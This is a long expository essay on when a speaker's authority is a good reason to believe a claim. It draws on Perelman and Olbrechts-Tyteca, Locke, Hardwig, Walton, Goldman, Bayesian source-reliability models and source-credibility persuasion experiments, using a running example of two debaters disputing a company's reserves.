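Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca noticed that people who attack authority are often attacking only the other side's authorities. Pascal mocked arguments that relied on men of influence, but he cited Saint Augustine, and Calvin rejected the authority of the Church while accepting that of the prophets. They also noticed that most authorities count only within a particular field, and that when two authorities conflict, people ask what each one's authority is based on. If A cites one auditor on the treatment of deposits and B cites another, the judge may ask which auditor knows the relevant accounting rules. A and B also risk some of their own credibility by relying on these auditors.

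### Severance and restraint

Nobody has enough prestige to make an audience believe that 2 + 2 = 5, and if even the most respected accountant announced that 31 was more than 40, the accountant's reputation would suffer. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca use *severance* for techniques that stop the influence between person and act in one direction. One is to treat the act as stating an agreed fact or truth, so that it no longer matters who states it. Both debaters accept that the reserves opened the year at 40 million, so neither's reputation affects the judge's view of that figure.

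Severance can also protect the person from the act when people regard that person as perfect. Leibniz imagined a man of such proven virtue that judges would unanimously acquit him on evidence that could get anyone else convicted, and he applied the same reasoning to God. A judge who applied it to A would treat all evidence against A as an illusion.

Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca use a story from Locke to illustrate how an agreed fact can defeat prestige. The king of Siam believed everything a Dutch ambassador told him about Holland until the ambassador said that water there sometimes became hard enough in cold weather to carry an elephant. The king then decided that the ambassador was a liar. The ambassador was telling the truth, but the king had taken a generalisation from life in a warm country as fact. Agreed facts can therefore weaken a truthful speaker's prestige as well as a liar's.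 If the judge had always assumed that deposits are never reserves, B's correct figure of 44 million would sound like a lie.

Institutions deliberately sever acts from persons. In some competitions, judges assess work without knowing whose it is, and others rely on measured performance. Many legal rules classify an act without regard to who did it. Perelman says that people want this objectivity because they find it easier to agree about acts than about persons. The organisers of the accounts debate could remove the speakers' names and qualifications and have the judge assess one claim at a time. Software that verifies quotations does something similar for one kind of claim.

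Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca warn that these procedures have drawbacks. Criminal law, for example, had recently begun to fit punishment to the individual again. Hiding A's identity would keep the judge from being overawed by thirty years of auditing experience, but it would also conceal a conviction for fraud.

How much the drawbacks matter depends on the claim. Pareto pointed out that Euclid's proofs would be just as good if Euclid had been a murderer and a thief. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca agree, but add that a recommendation carries less weight when the person making it stands to gain from it. They side with the English logician Richard Whately, who thought we should completely ignore an advocate's character only in matters of strict science, and then only when arguing with scientific people. A's arithmetic is like Euclid's proofs, but A's word for the closing figure is more like the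 recommendation.

Complete severance is rare in ordinary argument. People more often use techniques of *restraint*, which reduce the influence without stopping it. One is bias, which means interpreting an act to fit what they already think of the person. If B adds up a column wrongly, a sympathetic judge may put it down to haste, call it an exception, or decide that it has no bearing on B's understanding of deposits. Speakers use restraint as well. A might praise B's general competence before attacking B's figure, to seem impartial, or might claim to be merely reading out what the company wrote, so that the judge's doubts about A do not count against the statement.

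### The speech as an act of the speaker

Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca treat a speech as an act that listeners connect especially closely with the speaker. The speaker matters least in formal deduction and more as wording becomes ambiguous and intentions important. Jurors judge the same remark differently depending on whether it comes from the judge, the defence or the prosecution.

Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca discuss the psychologist Solomon Asch's criticism of experiments on prestige. In these experiments, people usually rated their agreement with statements, then later rated the same statements with authors' names attached. Experimenters attributed any change in agreement to the author's prestige. Asch objected that a statement may mean something different when it comes from somebody else. For example, "The company's reserves are adequate" sounds like reassurance from the finance director,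 but it is a damaging admission from a creditor who is suing the company. A judge who finds the statement more convincing from the creditor may be interpreting it sensibly, without any deference to creditors. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca concluded that the influence of prestige is less irrational and more complicated than psychologists had supposed.

A speech also changes the speaker's standing. Weak or unintelligible arguments damage it, while vigorous reasoning and a clear style improve it. Speakers who praise themselves usually seem ridiculous, so the chairman of a meeting praises them instead. Personal attacks tend to discredit the attacker, which Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca attribute partly to the prestige of science and its methods. They make an exception for attacks that disqualify an unreliable witness.

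Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca go further than Aristotle. They regard a speaker's public life, which he left out of the art of rhetoric, as a long prelude to the speech. They give no fixed list of qualities like his three, because the criteria for prestige differ from one group to another. They also hold that the audience's view of the speaker changes how it understands and evaluates the argument, so unlike him they do not treat character and argument as separate means of persuasion. They extend rhetoric beyond crowds and courts to written texts, conversations between two people and private deliberation.

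### Whose universal audience?

Critics have asked whether the universal audience is anything more than the speaker's own opinion. Pareto had already remarked that appeals to universal agreement are often unwarranted generalisations from one person's intuition, and Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca call his observation penetrating. The University of Notre Dame Press, which publishes the English translation, says the universal audience is never fixed and depends on the orator.

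The lecture *Perelman's Universal Audience* (2002) presents the difficulty as a dilemma, following the philosopher James Crosswhite. If the universal audience believes only what literally everybody believes, its beliefs have too little content to settle anything, and it would have no view on how to classify short-term deposits. If it has definite views, they come from a particular culture or individual.

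Crosswhite thought that the distinction between fact and right offered Perelman a solution, since a speaker can appeal to what people ought to accept without claiming that they all do. The lecturer sees a new problem in this, because anyone who can follow a complicated argument belongs to an educated elite. The more demanding the standard becomes, the fewer people can meet it.

The lecturer answers that people can also use the universal audience to criticise a rule that others defend in its name. The lecturer's example is an open letter to Jack Straw, then the British Home Secretary, from a victim of torture under General Pinochet in Chile. The Law Lords had granted Pinochet immunity for crimes committed before 1988. The letter-writer acknowledges the date and appeals to what any human being would feel about the torture. On this view, people can judge an argument's quality afterwards, by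 whether it withstands attempts to refute it.

In *Persuasion, Rhetoric and Authority*, Scarantino accepts that the speaker constructs the universal audience, but denies that addressing it means making a speech so general that it has no content.

Jean-Paul Sartre complained that writers imagine an endless future public to make up for the small one they have, when they should be addressing everyone in their own society. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca answered that Sartre expected reasonable readers to judge this complaint, so he too was appealing to a universal audience. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to abandon the idea of a universal audience, but it doesn't show that any particular speaker has imagined that audience correctly. A and B can each insist that all reasonable people agree with them about the deposits. The judge cannot use the concept to decide which of them is right,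 although B can use it to challenge A by producing some reasonable accountants who disagree with A.

### Good arguments and effective ones

If argument aims at adherence, A's misleading quotation looks like a good argument, because it won adherence. *Perelman, Informal Logic and the Historicity of Reason* (Tindale, 2006) discusses critics who find an extreme relativism in the new rhetoric and think it invites speakers to exploit their audiences. Tindale replies that Perelman cared about justice throughout his career, and that Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca contrasted argument with force because someone who argues with people appeals to their free judgment. This reply is fair to Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca, but it concerns how speakers should treat an audience, and the judge still has no way of telling whether A treated the audience that way.

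Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca say that in judging an argument's value we should consider the quality of the minds it has convinced. By this standard, an argument that wins over careful, disinterested people is better than one that works only on the ignorant. The standard is somewhat circular, since people often recognise a good mind by the arguments it accepts. It also fails when the audience lacks information. An excellent judge who has never seen the accounts could still believe A.

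Tindale accepts that evaluating an argument must involve more than finding out whether it gained adherence. The philosopher Trudy Govier points out that people writing for the mass media cannot know what their readers believe, so she prefers to ask whether a premise is, for example, common knowledge or reliable testimony. Tindale answers that common knowledge is always the knowledge of some group, so Govier's test still depends on an audience.

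He is right about common knowledge, but the company's closing balance does not depend on what any group knows or accepts. We need the notion of a true premise, as well as adherence, to say whether the judge reached the right verdict. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca leave room for this by treating truth and adherence as separate subjects. Their theory is better at explaining why a judge believed A than at showing whether the judge should have.

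### Predictions about debate judges

Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca did not run experiments. They doubted that laboratory methods could determine the value of arguments in law or philosophy, but they thought psychologists could usefully test which arguments work once someone had analysed how those arguments are built. The following predictions are inferences from their account, and they did not state them in this form.

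We should expect judges to find it hard to assess credibility and argument independently. If an experimenter gives two groups the same speech, but attributes it to a respected accountant in one and to a student in the other, the groups should rate both the speaker and the argument differently. If the experimenter then inserts an obvious error, the speaker's credibility should fall too. Neither result would prove the judges unreasonable, because a good argument is some evidence of competence and, as Asch warned, the attribution may change what the speech means. Asking the judges to restate the argument in their own words would help detect such a change.

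Prestige should also count for less when it conflicts with something everyone accepts. This resembles the expectation drawn from Aristotle, that credibility matters most where claims are hardest to check, but the two differ when people agree on something they cannot check. The judge has never verified the opening balance of 40 million and accepts it because nobody disputes it. Suppose A, whom the judge respects, said that the reserves had opened at 30 million. Aristotle's principle would suggest that A's standing could still do much to persuade the judge, who cannot look the figure up. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca's account suggests that it would do little and that A would lose standing. The effect should be just as strong when the agreed fact is false, as it was for the king of Siam.

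Finally, rules that hide the speaker's identity should weaken the influence of prestige without removing it. We would expect the same from Aristotle's account, since a judge can still form an opinion of an unnamed speaker from the speech. An experimenter could also shuffle the claims so that the judge could not tell which came from the same debater. This should weaken the influence further, because an error in one claim would no longer count against the others, but the judge would also lose a legitimate reason to doubt a debater who had already misreported a figure.

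## When a speaker's word is a good reason to believe

For a long time, logic textbooks listed the appeal to authority among the fallacies. On that view, a judge who accepts debater A's closing figure of 31 million because A seems knowledgeable and honest is making a mistake. Many philosophers now reject the view because nobody can check more than a small part of what they believe. But they disagree about what a listener needs to know about a speaker, and about what to do when two apparently well-informed speakers contradict each other.

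### Locke on arguing from modesty

The fallacy's Latin name, *argumentum ad verecundiam* (argument from modesty), comes from John Locke's *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2* (1690). Locke describes four ways people try to win others' agreement, or at least silence them. One is to cite people whose learning, rank or power has earned them a reputation, so that anyone who disagrees looks arrogant. A would do this by telling the judge, "I've audited companies for thirty years, and you've never read a balance sheet." The judge may then feel too embarrassed to object, despite having learned nothing about the reserves.

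Another way, which Locke calls *ad ignorantiam*, is to demand that opponents either accept a proof or produce a better one. A third, *ad hominem*, is to press them with the consequences of their own principles. Locke thinks only the fourth, which offers proofs drawn from "the foundations of knowledge or probability", teaches anybody anything. People may fail to contradict a speaker out of modesty or fail to produce a better argument out of ignorance, and even if they are wrong, the speaker may be wrong too.

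Locke objected to speakers who use respect to stop people disagreeing, but he did not reject all reliance on other people's word. In the next chapter, on religious faith, he says that where reason yields only probability, the mind should accept testimony from one "who cannot err, and will not deceive". He was describing God as perfectly competent and honest, and human speakers can have both qualities to a lesser degree. A judge could therefore follow Locke and still give A's word some weight if the judge had grounds for thinking A informed and truthful, which A's demand for respect does not provide.

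### Hardwig on depending on experts

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He argues that people have good reasons to believe something if they have good reasons to believe that *somebody else* has good reasons to believe it. They need not know the other person's reasons, and might not understand them. If such beliefs were irrational, Hardwig says, people would become less rational as their society learned more.

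Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle-physics paper with 99 authors, for which about 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 working years collecting data. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concludes that being rational sometimes means refusing to think for oneself. A layperson can raise objections, but should let the expert decide whether they are good.

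Hardwig also claims, oddly, that the listener's reason for believing is not evidence. He would say that the case for the 31 million gets no stronger when the judge learns that A has read the accounts. In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Almassi accepts that people depend on experts but rejects this claim, and he seems to be right. If A usually reports such figures correctly, A's report makes the 31 million more probable, which is what most people mean by evidence. Hardwig is right, though, that the report has no value apart from the accounts behind it, and a judge who had read them would learn nothing more from A.

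Hardwig says a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is protecting colleagues. He thinks these objections matter more to laypeople than to fellow experts, who can test a biased colleague's arguments. He concedes that when experts disagree and a layperson cannot rank them, the layperson must suspend judgment or choose on some non-rational basis. Both exceptions apply to the accounts dispute, because A and B each want to win and contradict each other. Hardwig's advice therefore leaves the judge with little to do except suspend judgment.

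Willard (1990), in *Authority*, argues that it is presumptively rational to defer to authorities, but that doing so cuts debate short. He does not think asking individuals to master complex fields is a satisfactory answer.

### Walton's critical questions

Douglas Walton, a philosopher of argument, proposed that listeners accept an expert's word provisionally and keep asking questions about it. In *On a razor's edge* (2014), he sets out the argument from expert opinion as follows: a source is an expert in a subject; the source asserts a claim that belongs to that subject; so the claim is true. He calls the argument *defeasible*, meaning that it can be reasonable to accept now and to give up when new information arrives. He matches it with six critical questions:

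1. Expertise: how credible is the speaker as an expert?
2. Field: is the speaker an expert in the field to which the claim belongs?
3. Opinion: what did the speaker assert that implies the claim?
4. Trustworthiness: is the speaker personally reliable?
5. Consistency: does the claim agree with what other experts assert?
6. Backup evidence: does the speaker have evidence for the assertion?

The opinion question would help the judge most with A's quotation. The annual report states that cash at bank declined, but A concluded that the reserves fell. A judge who asks exactly what the company wrote can notice the difference without knowing any accounting.

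Walton also asks whether the expert is unbiased, honest and conscientious. He cites a study by Haynes and colleagues (2012), who interviewed Australian ministers, advisers and civil servants about how they chose researchers to consult. The interviewees looked for competence, integrity and benevolence, which are very close to Aristotle's practical wisdom, virtue and goodwill.

Walton and the computer scientist Thomas Gordon decided that only some of these questions make an argument fail as soon as they are asked. If B asks A for evidence, A must produce some or the argument fails. If B asks whether A is honest, A may reply "of course", and B then has to give a reason for doubt. Otherwise, B could defeat any speaker just by raising suspicions. If B shows that A misreported another figure, B has *undercut* A's argument, meaning that A's word no longer supports the claim, but B has not shown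 that the claim is false. The judge should stop relying on A for the 31 million, but still has no evidence for the 44 million.

The questions are more useful for exposing a weak appeal to authority than for choosing between two strong ones. *Expert Authority and Ad Verecundiam Arguments* (2010) points out that Walton's test seems to require the listener to know who is an expert in which area, and the judge may be unable to tell.

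### The novice and two experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks whether a novice can ever be justified in trusting one of two people more than the other when both claim to be experts and they contradict each other. The novice has no opinions on the subject, or none worth relying on, and cannot become an expert in time.

Goldman argues that the non-reductionists' default trust in what people say does not help here, because nobody can be entitled, all things considered, to believe two claims that plainly contradict each other. The novice needs evidence about the speakers. Goldman imagines a driver resting in a parked car with his eyes closed while somebody describes the passing traffic to him. He then opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. The judge would be in the same position on learning that A had never opened the accounts.

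Goldman considers five sources of evidence:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's;
- agreement from other experts;
- other experts' assessments of the two rivals, including formal qualifications;
- the rivals' interests and biases;
- their track records.

He begins with arguments, and distinguishes *esoteric* statements, which a novice cannot verify, from *exoteric* ones, which a novice can. For the judge, the statement that 31 is less than 40 is exoteric, while statements about the closing balance and the company's policy on deposits are esoteric.

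An argument can then justify a belief in two ways. In *direct* justification, the listener has good reason to accept the premises and to think that they support the conclusion. A's argument cannot justify the judge's belief in this way while the closing balance remains unchecked. In *indirect* justification, the listener infers from how a speaker handles the dispute that the speaker knows more and is therefore more likely to be right. In Goldman's example, one expert in a debate answers every piece of evidence the other offers, while the other never answers any. The novice cannot tell whether the answers are correct, but the first expert's greater knowledge may be the best explanation of the pattern.

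Suppose A quotes the sentence about cash at bank, and B replies that the company moved 13 million into deposits and counts them as reserves. A then repeats the quotation and doesn't mention the deposits. The judge still has only B's word for the deposits, but can see that B answered A's evidence and A didn't respond to that answer. That is some reason to think B knows the accounts better. If the debate software then lets B quote the next line and the company's definition of reserves, the judge can follow the argument without inferring anything about B's competence.

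Indirect justification is risky because Goldman asks only for an *ostensible* rebuttal. A could answer B with a fluent paragraph about liquidity classifications that has nothing to do with the deposits, and an inattentive judge would count it as a reply. Goldman admits that quick, smooth answers are a poor guide, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing much. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warned that demeanour is especially untrustworthy where people pay a lot for it, as they do in adversarial courts. The judge has a partial defence, because a judge often needs no expertise to notice that a reply doesn't mention the point it is supposed to answer.

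### Evidence from outside the argument

**Agreement.** If ten financial analysts side with A, the judge might feel safe in following them. Goldman shows that this depends on how they reached their opinions. A report supports a claim to the extent that the report is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false, and the ratio of these two probabilities is called the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose one analyst has already endorsed the 31 million. A second analyst's agreement adds support only if

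P(second agrees | first endorses, claim true) > P(second agrees | first endorses, claim false).

A guru's devoted follower agrees with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong. The probability of agreement is 1 in both cases, so the follower's agreement adds no evidence. An analyst who copies another analyst 40% of the time, regardless of the truth, also adds none. The second analyst's agreement would add evidence if it came from reading the accounts independently, or from looking for flaws in the first analyst's reasoning and finding none.

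In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea but denies Goldman's general principle that such non-independent opinions add no weight. One difficulty with the principle is that some people choose carefully whom to copy. If the second analyst copies only colleagues with good records, the copying is evidence that the first analyst is reliable. This case is consistent with Goldman's inequality, since such a person is more likely to copy an analyst who is right. But it does mean that the judge cannot dismiss an opinion merely because it is second-hand.

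Goldman treats qualifications as another form of agreement, because established experts award them to people who have mastered what those experts consider fundamental. If A is a chartered accountant and B is not, the judge has a reason to prefer A's view on whether deposits count as reserves. The qualification is much weaker evidence that A is reporting the closing balance honestly. A whole profession can also overrate its own expertise. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the expertise of mental-health professionals was very much in doubt despite their credentials.

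**Interests.** Goldman thinks that if a novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about the other expert, and nothing else to go on, the novice should trust the other expert more. He cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. If A would make money from a fall in the company's share price, the judge should trust A less. Both A and B want to win the debate, so that motive doesn't help the judge choose between them.

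Goldman considers an expert's track record possibly the novice's best evidence. He argues that novices can sometimes check whether an expert was right in the past, even if they cannot judge the subject, because a statement that only experts can assess (esoteric) can later become one that anyone can check (exoteric). In 2000, ordinary people could not say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anybody standing in the street there on that day will know. Similarly, if A and B argued about earlier years' balances before the company published them, the judge can now look up who was right.

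Luck is less likely to explain a good record when the questions have many possible answers. Someone guessing whether the reserves rose or fell would be right five years in a row about 3% of the time, but would hardly ever guess five closing balances to the nearest million. Even an excellent record is limited evidence of A's accuracy in a debate, because A is trying to win the debate and may have been trying to be accurate on the earlier occasions.

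Goldman admits that a juror cannot leave court to investigate the witnesses' records, and he calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) agrees that it is unpromising for novices to settle the question themselves, but is more pessimistic than Goldman about the alternatives. For the accounts judge, the best evidence on Goldman's list would be old predictions that the judge can now check, but the debate itself provides none. The debate does show how A and B handle each other's points, but this is the evidence that a skilled speaker can most easily fake.

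### How far one report should move the judge

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi has argued that appeals to expert opinion are generally weak. According to Botting (2018) in *Two Types of Arguments from Position to Know*, Mizrahi's argument is that an expert's word is a weak reason to believe a claim unless it makes the claim significantly more likely to be true, and that research on expertise shows it does not. The research may justify doubts about many experts, but it is hard to extend to someone reading a balance off a page. Mizrahi's condition is still a good one, and probability theory makes it possible to calculate when a speaker meets it.

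In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann model a source that may or may not be reliable. A simple version works as follows. With probability *r*, the speaker reports the truth. Otherwise, the speaker pays no attention to the truth and asserts the claim with probability *a*. Someone like this asserts a true claim with probability r + (1 − r)a, and a false one with probability (1 − r)a. If *h* is the judge's probability for the claim before hearing the speaker, Bayes' rule gives the probability afterwards:

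P(claim | report) = h[r + (1 − r)a] / [hr + (1 − r)a].

Suppose a = 0.5 and the judge is initially 40% sure that the reserves closed at 31 million. If r = 0.8, A would assert the figure 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. The judge's probability should therefore rise to 0.36/0.42, or about 86%.

| Speaker | Asserts the claim if true | Asserts it if false | Judge's probability afterwards |
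|---|---|---|---|
| Usually reports the truth (r = 0.8) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.86 |
| Seldom reports the truth (r = 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Advocate who asserts it regardless | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |

The advocate's assertion leaves the judge's probability at 0.40, however expert the advocate is, because the judge would have heard it whether or not it was true. The same applies to debaters when experimenters assign them a side. Their assertion alone gives the judge no reason to believe the answer, although the evidence they find for it may.

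The same method works when two speakers disagree. If A asserts the 31 million and B denies it, and they each have *r* = 0.8 and err independently, their reports cancel out and the judge returns to 0.40. If B's *r* is only 0.2, the judge should end up at 0.80. This puts Goldman's problem in numbers, but the judge still has to find out each speaker's *r*, which is the difficult part.

In Bovens and Hartmann's version, *r* is the judge's probability that the speaker is reliable, and a speaker's assertion changes *r* as well. When A asserts something that the judge thought only 40% likely, the judge's trust in A should fall from 0.80 to 0.76. If the judge had thought it only 1% likely, trust should fall to about 0.07, while the probability of the claim rises only to about 0.08. The king of Siam reasoned in much this way when he heard about ice. Some of what Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca called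 act-person interaction is therefore rational, even when it leads to a false conclusion.

In the model, an unreliable speaker ignores the truth, so the model doesn't cover liars. Suppose A would assert the figure 90% of the time if it were false but only 30% of the time if it were true. A's assertion should then *lower* the judge's probability from 0.40 to about 0.18. The judge also needs roughly the right values for *r* and *a*. If the judge sets *r* at 0.8 because A sounds confident, but A is really an advocate, the judge will get 0.86 when the evidence supports only 0.40, even though the arithmetic is correct.

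The psychologists Ulrike Hahn, Adam Harris and their colleagues have used Bayesian reasoning as a standard for evaluating arguments. By this standard, a judge who ignores a source's reliability will be too confident in some claims and not confident enough in others. Finding out whether real judges weigh sources this way requires experiments.

### What an opponent's silence is worth

B can give the judge information by not objecting. Suppose A makes a claim that the judge thinks 40% likely, and debaters in B's position challenge 70% of false claims and 10% of true ones. B says nothing. A true claim escapes challenge 90% of the time and a false one 30% of the time, so the judge's probability should rise to

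(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.36/0.54, or about 0.67.

If B does challenge the claim, its probability should fall to about 0.09. The calculation doesn't depend on A's honesty, so an informed opponent's silence can give the judge a reason to believe what A said even if A is an advocate whose word alone is no evidence. The judge has no such reason to believe a consultant who faces no opponent.

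Locke would rightly object that failing to answer an argument does not make it true. In this example, a third of the unchallenged claims are false. If A's case needs three such claims, and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is only about 30%. But in Locke's examples, people stay silent out of modesty or ignorance. Silence is better evidence when the opponent knows the facts and wants to win.

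The result depends on B challenging false claims much more often than true ones. If B has not read the accounts, B may challenge both equally often, and silence then leaves the judge's probability at 0.40. B may also lack the space to reply. If the rules let B challenge only half the claims B would otherwise dispute, the challenge rates fall to 35% for false claims and 5% for true ones, and silence raises the judge's probability only to about 0.49.

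A's choice of claims also matters, because the 70% rate is an average over false claims, and some are much harder to catch than others. If the only false claims A makes are ones that B has a 20% chance of challenging, the judge should give an unchallenged claim a probability of about 0.43. A judge who still uses the average will badly overestimate that probability.

If a judge always lowers the probability of a disputed claim to 0.09, B has a reason to dispute every claim, true or false. Once B does so, the fact that B disputes a claim is no longer informative, and the judge has to consider B's argument against it.

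The judge should also not treat each silence as separate evidence. B may let ten claims pass because all ten are true, or because B has stopped paying attention. In the second case the ten silences have a single cause, so they are no better evidence than one, just as ten analysts who copied the same report are no better evidence than one analyst.

Finally, B must be free to disagree. Gilbert reports his Asian students told him they never argue with their elders. He also mentions Malcolm Gladwell's disputed claim that a Korean Air flight crashed in 1997 because a culture of deference kept the co-pilot from arguing forcefully with the pilot. If B is a junior accountant and A is a senior partner at the same firm, B may know the figure is wrong and still say nothing.

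## Experiments on source credibility and argument quality

Psychologists test the effect of credibility by giving different people the same message attributed to different sources. In the older experiments that Asch criticised, people rated statements while they could see the supposed author's name. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, instead put the names on short articles and afterwards asked readers for their own opinions without mentioning the authors.

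The readers were history students at Yale. They filled in a survey about their opinions on many subjects and about which writers and publications they trusted. Five days later, a guest lecturer gave them a booklet of four articles. One discussed whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. Some students read it under the name of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, and others under the name of *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. In the survey, 93.7% had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1.3% for *Pravda*. The other articles were about antihistamines, a steel shortage and the future of cinemas. Each article had a version for and a version against, and either version could carry either source's name.

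Sixty-one students attended all three sessions and read four articles each, which makes 244 readings. In the table, the net change is the percentage of readings that moved a student towards the article's position minus the percentage that moved a student away from it.

| | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Net change of opinion, immediately | 23.0% | 6.6% |
| Net change of opinion, after four weeks | 12.3% | 14.0% |
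| Facts remembered out of four, immediately | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| Facts remembered out of four, after four weeks | 2.58 | 2.67 |

The students learned as much from sources they distrusted as from those they trusted, but at first they were less willing to believe the distrusted sources. They also judged the same text differently depending on its source, as Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca's theory would predict. Among students who already agreed with an article, 71.7% thought the facts justified its conclusion when it was attributed to a trusted source, compared with 51.2% when it was attributed to a distrusted one. Among students who did not already agree, the figures were 50.0% and 36.7%.

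Four weeks later, the trusted sources had lost their advantage. Psychologists call a distrusted source's delayed gain in influence the *sleeper effect*. Hovland and Weiss suggested that students stopped connecting an article with its source faster than they forgot what the article said. Distrust of *Pravda* would then weaken belief in its article on submarines only while students still connected the two. Kelman and Hovland (1953), in *"Reinstatement" of the Communicator in Delayed Measurement of Opinion Change*, found that reminding people of the speaker brought the difference back. However, in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (2004), a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies), Kumkale and Albarracín found the effect mainly where both the arguments and the reason for distrust had made a strong impression at first.

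When a debate judge gives a verdict immediately, the speakers' credibility still has its full influence. In a long debate, a judge might remember a number from the first round but forget that it came from a debater who has since misquoted the accounts.

Hovland and Weiss had no neutral source for comparison, so they could not tell whether trusted names increased belief or distrusted names reduced it. The effect also varied with the subject. Oppenheimer's name produced a net opinion change of 36.0%, while *Pravda*'s produced none. But on the future of cinemas, a film-gossip columnist whom few students trusted was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine.

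### Two models of persuasion

By the 1970s, credibility had mattered a great deal in some experiments and very little in others. Two theories attributed the difference to how much people think about a message.

In their *elaboration likelihood model*, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo argued that people think an argument through, or "elaborate" on it, only if they have a motive, such as being affected by the outcome, and are able to, which takes time, knowledge and freedom from distraction. People who meet both conditions take the *central route*, responding to the arguments with thoughts for or against and forming their opinion from those thoughts. People who lack either take the *peripheral route* and rely on a cue such as the speaker's expertise. From a review of earlier research, Petty and Cacioppo concluded that opinions formed by the central route last longer and better predict what people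 do.

Shelly Chaiken's *heuristic-systematic model* is similar. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015), in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, describe *systematic* processing as an attempt to understand all the available information. In *heuristic* processing, people apply a rule of thumb such as "experts know best" or "consensus implies correctness". They prefer this because it takes less effort, but they also want a certain level of confidence. If the rule of thumb doesn't make them confident enough, they examine the arguments until they are or until they can do no more.

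Suppose the judge in the accounts dispute wants to be 90% sure, and A's qualifications are enough to make the judge 70% sure. The judge will work through the figures to make up the difference. A judge who only wants to be 65% sure won't look at the figures, because A's qualifications are already enough.

People may also want to defend an opinion they already hold or get along with somebody. Chaiken and Ledgerwood say that people defending an opinion choose rules of thumb that suit it. They trust experts who agree with them and apply a different rule, such as "outsiders can't be trusted", to experts who don't. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca made a similar observation earlier about people who attack authority.

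The two models differ in what effect the cue has once somebody starts thinking hard. Chaiken and Ledgerwood say that the elaboration likelihood model treated its two routes as mutually exclusive, although Petty and Cacioppo described a continuum between them. In Chaiken's model, people can use both kinds of processing at once. Arguments that contradict the cue may outweigh it, and arguments that agree with it may add to its effect. The cue can also bias how a person reads the arguments.

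### Expertise against arguments

Chaiken (1980) tested her model on undergraduates, who read an interview in which a university administrator either praised or disparaged students, then gave either two or six arguments for a policy change. Students who expected to discuss the policy later were more persuaded by six arguments than by two, and the administrator's likeability made no difference. Students who expected to discuss something else were influenced by his likeability but not by the number of arguments.

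Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, pointed out that people can notice how many arguments there are without thinking about any of them, so they used eight arguments every time and varied their quality. They played 145 University of Missouri undergraduates a recording proposing that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject. Half of the students believed the change might come the next year and affect them, and half that it would come in ten years. Half believed the recording came from a report by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, and half from a report by a class at a local high school. The table gives the students' average agreement on a standardised scale, on which 18 students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

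| | Next year, Commission | Next year, school class | In ten years, Commission | In ten years, school class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| Weak arguments | −0.38 | −0.58 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

Averaged across the cells, strong arguments raised agreement by about 1.1 among students who might have to take the exam, while the Commission's name raised it by only about 0.1. Among unaffected students, the name raised agreement by about 0.7 and strong arguments by about 0.3. The greater influence of expertise on the unaffected students was only just statistically significant (F = 3.92, p < .05).

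The students also rated how qualified the speaker was, on a scale from 1 to 11. The Commission's name raised the average rating from 5.7 to 6.8, while strong arguments raised it from 4.9 to 7.6. Strong arguments thus increased the speaker's credibility more than the Commission's name did, which supports the expectation, drawn from Aristotle, that an unknown speaker can build credibility within a speech.

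One strong argument was that such exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities, while a weak one was that a friend of the author's had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job. A thoughtful student would be right to prefer the first, but could not check whether any scores had risen. Students who took the central route still accepted unverified claims, choosing those that would be good reasons if true. A debater who invented statistics could therefore do well with a judge who thinks hard about arguments but cannot check them.

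### How credibility affects careful readers

Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994), in *Heuristic Processing Can Bias Systematic Processing*, gave people a favourable description of a new telephone answering machine. It came either from *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests products, or from a promotional pamphlet by the discount chain Kmart. Its arguments were strong, weak or a mixture of both. Some readers believed they were in a small group whose opinions would count heavily, and that the machine would be sold in their area. Others believed they were in a large group and that the machine would be sold elsewhere.

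Chaiken and Ledgerwood report that readers with little at stake relied on the source's credibility, however strong or weak the arguments were. Readers with more at stake relied on the arguments when these were clearly strong or clearly weak and the source's credibility suggested the opposite. When credibility and argument quality agreed, both influenced readers.

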